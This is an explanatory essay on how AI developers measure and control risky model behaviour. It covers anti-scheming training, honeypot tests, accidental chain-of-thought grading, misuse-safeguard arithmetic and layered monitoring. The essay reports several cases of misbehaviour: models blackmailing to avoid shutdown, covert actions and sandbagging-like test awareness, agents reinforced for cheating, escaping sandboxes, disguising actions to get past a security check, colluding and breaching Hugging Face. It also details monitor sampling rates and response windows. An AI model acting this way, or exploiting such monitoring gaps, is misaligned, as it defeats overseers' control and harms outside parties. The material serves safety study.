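In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train away scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. They measured covert actions, a simpler behaviour that OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the models to report violations and to refuse and escalate if they couldn't comply. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the training also included examples meant to stop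 the models from refusing ordinary requests.

The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. This was much better than training on the test, because different people had built the evaluations, using different methods from those used for the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction. A model that had only memorised its training tasks would be unlikely to improve this much on other tasks.

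But the models also became more aware that they were being tested, and this awareness itself reduces covert actions, as Hobbhahn described. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore come from models recognising tests more often, and the published figures don't separate this effect from a real change in the models. Awareness also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning for capability, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving out the anti-scheming training.

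A second measurement suggests that the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI tested the models on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, claim to have improved some code when it hadn't. Deception still fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the two reductions directly because the measurements use different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why this reduction was smaller.

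Another experiment in the study gives the most direct evidence that a score can improve while a fault remains. The researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then applied the alignment training. The training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back, The Decoder reports. A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the goal was gone. In a further experiment, more training aimed purely at performance increased covert actions again, so a good result can also become outdated before the model is released.

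### Later evidence from Anthropic

No outside group appears to have repeated the anti-scheming training on newer models. Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI models behaved worse in a safety test than in real use, which is a reason not to attribute the whole improvement to test awareness. The closest later experiment is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different fault but compared several kinds of training.

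Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously unethical actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In their first attempt to fix this, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, called honeypots because each tempts the model to misbehave. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

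Training on responses in which the model explained its ethical reasoning worked much better, reducing the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypot test to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger dataset. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out automated audits, so the honeypot result alone would have overstated the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

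Training worked better with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations are quite different from the honeypots, where the model faces the dilemma and has to act. Three million tokens of this advice data improved the honeypot score as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot data, and the resulting model also did better on the wider audit.

The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had different safety training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, though they come from one company, which used an older version of its own automated audit.

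New tests can also reveal faults that the old one didn't cover. In later simulations of realistic work, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf. A developer who kept running only the blackmail test would have missed these faults, though they don't mean that the work on blackmail failed.

### Rewarding written reasoning by accident

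On 7 May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its training had accidentally rewarded models partly for their written reasoning. The grader that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning is often another language model. OpenAI's policy is not to let graders judge the reasoning, but some graders had been able to see it. Rewarding a model for its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had warned.

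SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Instant through GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. The graders were supposed to reward useful work and to penalise unnecessary requests for confirmation and falling for prompt injections. It is somewhat reassuring that none was meant to suppress suspicious reasoning.

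The most detailed outside assessment is Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examines OpenAI's original post. (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and RL is reinforcement learning.) Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, saw a draft of the post before publication, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

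OpenAI thought the accident did little damage for two main reasons. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

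Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large effect less likely but can't rule out a small effect on rare behavior. Redwood says the graders scored 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those cases, the penalty would apply in 15 episodes per million. OpenAI's checks might not detect an effect this small, but in a very large training run it could be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

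The 1.5% figure is uncertain. SDP Noticias reports under 0.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and under 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, so one of the two sources may have confused the models. The smaller figure would reduce the 15 episodes to at most 6, which wouldn't change the argument much.

Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to leave out concerning thoughts. Even if it had, the reviewer expected a monitor to keep catching most harmful actions. The greater loss would be evidence about whether the models had bad goals. He also noted that a reader who suspected OpenAI of presenting evidence selectively would find the post "absolutely not convincing", because some of its claims rest on information that the company didn't publish.

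Anthropic had made similar mistakes on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes but didn't consider them a significant safety problem. Redwood points out that Anthropic's safety claims at the time didn't depend much on reading the model's reasoning, which limits the damage to those claims.

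Redwood thinks that reading 100 random examples of what the graders saw would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one, though the person checking would still have to know what to look for. For the smaller error the chance is at most about 1%, so a developer would need an automatic check.

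The same Redwood article, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Outsiders evidently can't tell whether a measurement is still kept out of training, and for several model releases the developers didn't know either.

### The case for training against known failures

A developer who discovers that its agent lies to customers can't leave the fault in place to keep a test informative. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can produce good behaviour but also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour, which the post considers very dangerous. A few results suggest that the training may be safe if the measures are strong and varied enough. Misbehaviour is hard to hide from many different detectors at once, and at some point behaving well may be easier to learn.

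Discarding failed models has its own problems. In the example where 10% of models are aligned, only 18% pass the test, so a developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. That is feasible if each attempt repeats only a short stage of post-training, but not if it means building a leading model from scratch. A held-out test also doesn't help much if aligned models are very rare. If only 1% are aligned and they pass twice as often as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Different training methods may also all fail for the same reason, in which case trying another one won't help.

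*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also questions whether training and validation can be cleanly separated. Almost everything in a model's training objective is somewhat related to good behaviour, so a developer is already training on many rough measures of alignment. On this view, the developer has to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back, and the choice affects both how well it can measure alignment and how much retraining costs.

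This reply makes a persuasive case for training against known failures, but it doesn't restore the value of the test that the developer trained on. How much that matters depends on how narrow the fault is. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, is sensible because the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix. But they regarded blackmail as a symptom of a wider failure, so they wanted training that would improve behaviour in situations unlike the test.

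### Keeping some measurements out of training

Held-out evaluation is the simplest safeguard, provided that the developer separates the held-out tests from the training tests before training starts. The two sets need to differ in more than wording. Redwood Research warns that if the same process generates both the training examples and the honeypots, and both look different from real use, training may make the model better at recognising tests. This is less likely if separate teams build the two sets by different methods, as in the anti-scheming study.

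A held-out test also becomes less reliable as a developer reuses it. Anthropic's standard process, as Kutasov and colleagues describe it, includes refining possible repairs until one generalises to a held-out evaluation. This is sensible, but it means the developer chooses among repairs by their score on that evaluation, which is a mild form of picking the best checkpoint. A second held-out test, run only after the developer has settled on a repair, would give a less biased result. If the model fails that test and the developer uses the failure to guide further training, the developer will need another test.

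A check by a different method protects against weaknesses that several tests share. Suppose a faulty model has a 30% chance of passing each of two tests. If the results are independent, it passes both only 9% of the time. If it passes by recognising test scenarios, and both tests look equally artificial, it could pass both almost 30% of the time, so the second test would add very little. A developer would probably learn more by comparing one scenario test with records of real use or measurements of the model's internal activity. Similarly, OpenAI thinks detecting scheming will probably require tools that reveal a model's motives as well as its inputs and outputs.

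Keeping the reasoning away from graders is mainly an engineering problem. Under OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, developers should not let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reports. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. After its own accident, OpenAI expanded software that searches the graders' input for text from the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests also changing only the reasoning in a sample of records and checking whether the reward changes. This would catch a leak even if the text had been reformatted so that a search missed it.

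Hiding the reasoning from graders protects it only partly. Rewards for a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, and developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on habits from a flawed training run. Redwood thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and advises companies and campaigners not to focus too much on preventing that mistake.

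## How findings set the choice and strength of controls

Retraining a model rarely removes a risk completely, so developers use controls to reduce the remaining risk. Each control interrupts a particular step on the way to harm, so developers have to know how the harm would happen before choosing one. To decide how strong the control must be, they also need to estimate how much harm the model would add without it.

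Some findings justify fairly light controls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once the model has that capability, the developer has to show that explicit measures keep the risk low.

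### Matching controls to routes to harm

Suppose specialists describe a route in which someone with little training opens an account, spends several weeks asking a model how to make a pathogen, and follows its answers in a rented laboratory. The developer could step in when the person opens the account, sends a question or receives an answer, but can do little about what happens in the laboratory.

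A developer needs input and output filters if assessors find that the model gives real help to someone who wants to cause harm and that its training doesn't always make it refuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards a hypothetical developer might use. One classifier rejects harmful requests before they reach the model. Another reads each request together with the answer, because an innocent-looking question can still produce a hazardous answer. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it uses the jailbreaks it has learned about to update the model and the filters.

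If testers find that banned users can easily come back, a developer needs identity checks, because a ban is only a nuisance to someone who can open a new account in two minutes. The hypothetical developer verifies its customers' identities, which makes it harder for a banned person to register again and makes any attempt look suspicious. It bans people who keep making suspicious requests and, after a human review, reports the worst cases to the authorities.

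Rate limits help when assessors find that the harm takes many requests. If searching a company's systems for flaws takes 20,000 requests, a cap of 500 a day stretches the job to 40 days, which gives the developer more time to notice. The cap doesn't stop someone who needs only ten answers. It also has to apply per verified person, not per account, or an attacker with 40 accounts can finish in a day.

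Tiered access makes sense for a skill that can do harm or good depending on who uses it. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software can help people fix them or exploit them. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name those organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

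A model can also cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI listed this as a route to harm for Astra and noted that it applies inside the company as well as after release. If tests show that an agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, the developer needs a monitor that watches what the agent does and can stop it. A filter for harmful requests won't help much, because the request may be ordinary.

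How quickly the monitor must work depends on the time between the first warning sign and the damage. A person has time to intervene if an agent needs a day to break into another company's network, but not if it can delete a database in two seconds. In the second case, the developer should remove the agent's permission to delete the database or require approval first.

Isolation is necessary when a model could do serious damage and the developer can't yet vouch for its behaviour, which is usually the case during training. OpenAI now trains its frontier models in sandboxes and virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Isolation gets harder once employees start using a model for real work. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, OpenAI staff can then give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's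 code.

Securing the weights matters most when assessors find that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, because a thief can run a copy with no filters, identity checks or monitors. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* lists control of access to model weights among the measures OpenAI has announced. Developers can also slow theft by capping traffic out of the cluster, because the weights are large. If they take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 20 gigabytes a day, copying them over the network takes at least 100 days.

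### How much may get past the safeguards

Once a developer knows which controls it needs, it can estimate how well they have to work. In a hypothetical case, people make 1,000 attempts a year at some serious harm. Without the model, 0.2% of them succeed, or 2 a year. With an unprotected model, 1% succeed, or 10 a year, so the model adds 8 successes a year.

Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.4 added successes a year, or two every five years. When the safeguards stop someone from getting help, that person carries on without the model and again has a 0.2% chance of success. Added successes a year then equal 8 times the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, so that share can be at most 0.4 / 8, or 5%.

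In general, the largest acceptable share is *L* = *T* / (*N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)), where *T* is the tolerance and *N* is the number of attempts a year. *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that it succeeds with an unprotected model. If *L* is 1 or more, the model is within the tolerance without safeguards.

The model's effect on success is usually hard to measure. If the assessed effect is only a third of the true effect, the model adds 24 successes a year, and the limit falls to 0.4 / 24, or 1.7%. Safeguards that just met the 5% limit would then allow 1.2 added successes a year, three times the tolerance.

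| Assumption | Successes the unprotected model adds each year | Largest share of attempts that may get past |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment is right | 8 | 5% |
| Twice as many people try | 16 | 2.5% |
| The assessed effect is three times too low | 24 | 1.7% |
| Both | 48 | 0.8% |

An error of this size is quite possible. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the interval for the increase in success was nearly four times the central estimate. A developer who based the strength of its filters on the central estimate would be taking a considerable risk.

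The limit applies to whole attempts, each of which may involve hundreds of requests, so a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests may not meet it. Adding a second safeguard helps, but often less than it would if the two worked independently. If a filter stops 80% of attempts and identity checks stop 75% of the rest, 5% get through. But people who get past the filter are probably more capable than average. If the identity checks stop only half of them, 10% get through, and the model adds 0.8 successes a year, twice the tolerance.

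A stricter limit also takes more testing to confirm. If no attempt gets past the safeguards, about 60 independent attempts support the 5% limit with 95% confidence, while the 1.7% limit needs about 180. When each attempt takes a skilled tester days or weeks, the roughly 120 extra attempts are expensive.

### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost an attacker

The calculation above assumes that safeguards either stop an attempt or don't affect it. In practice, they often slow people down, and some of those people give up. Clymer and colleagues measure this delay and convert it into an estimate of risk. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an effort as an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

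Specialists first write requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Paid testers then try to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each tester takes. It grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Banning testers whenever they look suspicious would keep interrupting the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

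The next step is to estimate how long novices are willing to persist. Let *f*(*t*) be the distribution of the time they will spend, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, *a* the expected number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from each success. The yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk that the model adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the model contains the success curve for the unprotected one, evidently a slip.)

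In the calculation, safeguards shift the success curve later, so a novice needs more time to reach the same chance of success. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time implied by the testers' results.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can ask for five a day. That takes 20 days with an unprotected model, or 60 if safeguards add 40 days. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get all the answers by 90%. That is roughly like letting 10% of attempts through, so it would exceed the 5% limit in the simpler calculation.

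Clymer and colleagues also estimate how quickly a developer must react when safeguards fail. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request. With their example numbers, risk exceeded the tolerated level about three months later, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. A developer who promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The developer would have to keep testing after release, since far more people will be looking for weaknesses then.

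The method doesn't suit every danger. A one-month response would come too late if someone could do great harm within a few days or with a handful of answers. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose numbers cautious enough to compensate. They assume, for instance, that a newly public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try to misuse the model, which seems optimistic. Nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist, so the developer has to ask experts to guess. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution can raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

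Even so, the fuller method is clearly better than reporting that testers found a filter "robust". It relates the testers' hours to risk, and a developer can change one guess at a time to see which ones affect the decision. I would trust it more to show that risk is rising than to show that it is below a particular number.

### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Developers often have to choose controls before they can quantify a model's effect. Clymer and colleagues recount that in February 2025 Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic activated those safeguards as a precaution in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

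ASL-3 combined filters for dangerous questions about weapons with tighter security for the model's weights, so it addressed both people who ask the model for help and people who try to steal it. In terms of the calculation above, Anthropic chose controls for the upper end of an uncertain range. This was reasonable for the filters, because inconveniencing some biologists with an unnecessary filter is much less harmful than omitting one that was needed, which could contribute to many deaths.

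Anthropic's current thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons require different evidence about its newest models. A trial with novices gives evidence about known weapons, but it can't show whether a model would help a well-funded team of experts make a new kind. Filters that slow novices may also do little to discourage such a team, which can spend months on the problem.

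### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains how the strength of monitoring depends on what assessors find. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

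The system first uses small classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. The classifiers pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

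Checking in stages saves a lot of computation. If a quick check uses 1 unit and a thorough one uses 100, checking 10,000 records thoroughly would take 1 million units. Checking them all quickly and then examining the most suspicious 2% thoroughly would take 30,000. The danger is that anything the quick check misses never gets a second look. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI therefore sets the first stage to flag generously and also passes on a random 5% of the activity it doesn't flag. A single missed event has only a 5% chance of being checked again, but if the first stage misses the same problem in 60 records, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will be.

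In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. Under a second target, the system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is sensible because the teams pause when they are uncertain. In November, OpenAI also described a central control that can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding how to respond.

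OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run models on the work it covers, though the figure varies a good deal between types of work. At 20%, a company that runs its agents on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more, or would have to cut the agents' work by a sixth to stay within 1,000.

False alarms take up people's time. If a monitor checks a million records a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, people have to review 1,000 false alarms a day. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping round-the-clock alerts for all its monitored work, so the company reserves those alerts for frontier training.

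In October OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents.

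These figures are OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because OpenAI had already studied the incident when it expanded the system. A real case from September is better evidence, though it is only one case and OpenAI's own account. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

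METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks in July and August and found gaps in its coverage. About 10% of the internal Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems, but the reviewers didn't assess the later changes. OpenAI hasn't published the share of misbehaviour its monitors detect, so outsiders can't calculate the residual risk.

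Findings about a model can also show that a monitor will be less useful. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". But it treats alignment as its main protection against the model's misbehaviour, which makes it more important to test alignment and to keep those tests informative.

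### Choosing controls without good assessments

Most companies that build agents have far fewer resources for this work. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. Each developer chose a risk their team had tried to reduce, then diagrammed its causes and consequences and the controls they used against each.

Ten of the 35 developers described lacking reliable ways to assess risks before choosing controls. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to tell whether an output was correct. Another couldn't get enough test examples from a client. Some doubted that standard benchmarks would reflect live use.

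The study can't establish how common these problems are, because the counts show only how many participants raised a subject in an interview, and all of them worked for one company. They all had experience addressing agent risks, so less experienced teams may well find addressing these risks harder.

Without good measurements, developers often relied on their own confidence in the system. Fourteen developers judged how urgent a risk was partly by how robust they thought the agent's components were. One was less concerned about invented tool calls because they believed larger models no longer made them. That may have been true, but an assessment should test such beliefs.

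Many of the controls made the agents less capable. Fifteen developers restricted an agent's ability to adapt, for example by fixing its steps in advance, and eight limited which tools it could use or how it could use them. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 mentioned the engineering costs. Thirteen said that mature controls for agents didn't yet exist.

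Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they also ran on language models. One team had built a second agent to check the first, but the checker couldn't always determine whether the first agent's explanation was relevant to the steps it recommended. A developer can rely on such a checker only after measuring how much it misses. Removing a permission or making an action reversible is cruder, but it limits the damage even when nobody knows how often the agent will fail.

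## How one assessment shapes several stages

If assessors discover that an agent sometimes gets out of its sandbox, the people training the model have to stop rewarding escapes, the people testing it need stronger isolation, and the people running the product have to decide which machines a customer's agent may reach. The finding alone doesn't specify these changes, so someone has to turn it into a separate requirement for each stage.

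### From one hazard to several requirements

Safety engineers do this with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It begins with losses, the outcomes an organisation can't accept, such as losing control of its own code. Elsewhere, "hazard" usually means an activity that could cause harm, but in STPA it means a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, then add what the organisation must do if the hazard arises anyway.

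*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One of the eight hazards it identifies is that safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short anyway, the company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

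We can trace this hazard through the stages of a model's life. Suppose assessors find that a new model will work on a problem for days, but the company designed its safeguards for models that stop after an hour.

| Stage | What keeps the safeguards matched to the model | What to do if the model gets ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice on long tasks, with rewards for stopping at a limit | Pause the run |
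| Testing | Test tasks as long as the real ones, in a sandbox that can withstand days of attempts | Stop the test and investigate |
| Internal deployment | Monitoring of whole sessions | Suspend access or shorten sessions |
| External deployment | A cap on how long customers' agents can run unattended | Lower the cap or return to the earlier model |

The middle column is mostly work for designers, and the right-hand column is for whoever is on duty when something goes wrong. A company that fills in only the middle column assumes that its designers will succeed.

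STPA also examines how a correct order can fail. Carlucci and colleagues consider an order to shut down an agent that arrives after the agent has done damage. This can happen without anything breaking, because the warning waited in a queue or the company's procedure for deciding took too long. The order works only if noticing, deciding and stopping together take less time than the agent needs to do harm. OpenAI's targets allow 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm, so an agent that needs 45 minutes could do harm even if everyone met their targets.

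A requirement also needs someone responsible for it. Carlucci and colleagues examined developers' published safety frameworks and other public documents, and found a named authority for expanding a model's deployment but none for reducing it, or for pausing or restricting a model. The companies may well have people with that authority, but outsiders can't check.

The analysis is based on public documents rather than observations of how any company works, and other analysts would probably list different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards because they lack the data to estimate how likely or severe each one is. STPA can therefore give a developer a good list of requirements, but deciding which to prioritize takes measurements like those in the earlier examples.

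### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI faced a similar problem with a real model in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

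In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on told entrants to submit results to a public website. The model followed those instructions instead, and after about an hour it found a way past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the technique. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, and the other entrants presumably didn't mind, but OpenAI couldn't take the information back.

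A more persistent model needs a stronger sandbox. Suppose each escape attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success. A model that gives up after five attempts escapes about 0.5% of the time, while one that makes 500 escapes about 39% of the time. Testing the same sandbox with an earlier, less persistent model would therefore have made it look much safer than it now is.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its actions, carried on, and told the user it was doing so. Individual steps could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught behaviour like this, and the company paused internal access to the model.

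OpenAI then made changes at several stages. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, with tasks closer in length and kind to real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. This suggests that the overstepping was at least partly due to forgetting. A model that oversteps in the ninth hour may have lost track of an instruction from the first, and penalising it for disobedience would be a poor way to improve its memory. Forgetting can't explain the disguised attempt, though, since the model wrote that it was getting round the check.

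OpenAI's controls included a new monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. The user can dismiss an alarm as false and let the work continue. This is convenient, but the user wants the work finished, so they may not be the best judge of whether it should be.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gave no rate, and the model didn't always repeat what it had done before. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. One of the misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. The low rating makes sense as a measure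 of the damage done, but it is a less reassuring reason to restore access, because the next such command might work.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The pause, repair and test fit the STPA constraint well, but they addressed the hazard only in staff's everyday use of a model. On the day OpenAI published its account, its security team linked the company's own agents to a much worse failure during testing.

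### A breach during an assessment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July test of several models' hacking skills. The models got out of their isolated environments, worked together without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this.

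OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need. To see what the models could do, it tested them without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Removing refusals and filters makes sense for this purpose, but a monitor that only watches and alerts staff can stay on, since it need not change the score.

OpenAI had monitors reading its models' reasoning during many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it had considered its highest-risk work, but not during these tests. OpenAI's later replay of the incident suggests that monitors could have warned staff in time. The company also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The prompt and software are controls that made the models less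 likely to misbehave, so controls can do more than catch what training failed to prevent.

The training and the test itself also contributed. During a training run that contributed to the main model, complex kinds of cheating became more common, and the training reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Some of them may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up.

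A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the breach. When the security team dealt with a related fault in early July, the leaders of that response didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the fault and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several such warning signs. In STPA terms this is missing feedback, because the people deciding whether to continue lacked information that another part of the company had.

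OpenAI's investigation led to changes in both training and controls. The table pairs them with the causes they address most directly.

| Cause | Change to training | Change to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents persisted with tasks they couldn't solve | Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Automated alerts when an agent's actions become dangerous |
| Training reinforced cheating | Graders that assess how the model completed a task | Monitoring of training runs and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
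| Agents adopted one another's goals | Practice in distrusting unauthorised instructions | Stronger isolation of workloads from each other |
| Early warnings didn't lead to a stop | None | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it |

The last row shows why retraining alone would not have been enough. A better-behaved model would have made the warnings less urgent, but they still would not have reached the right people.

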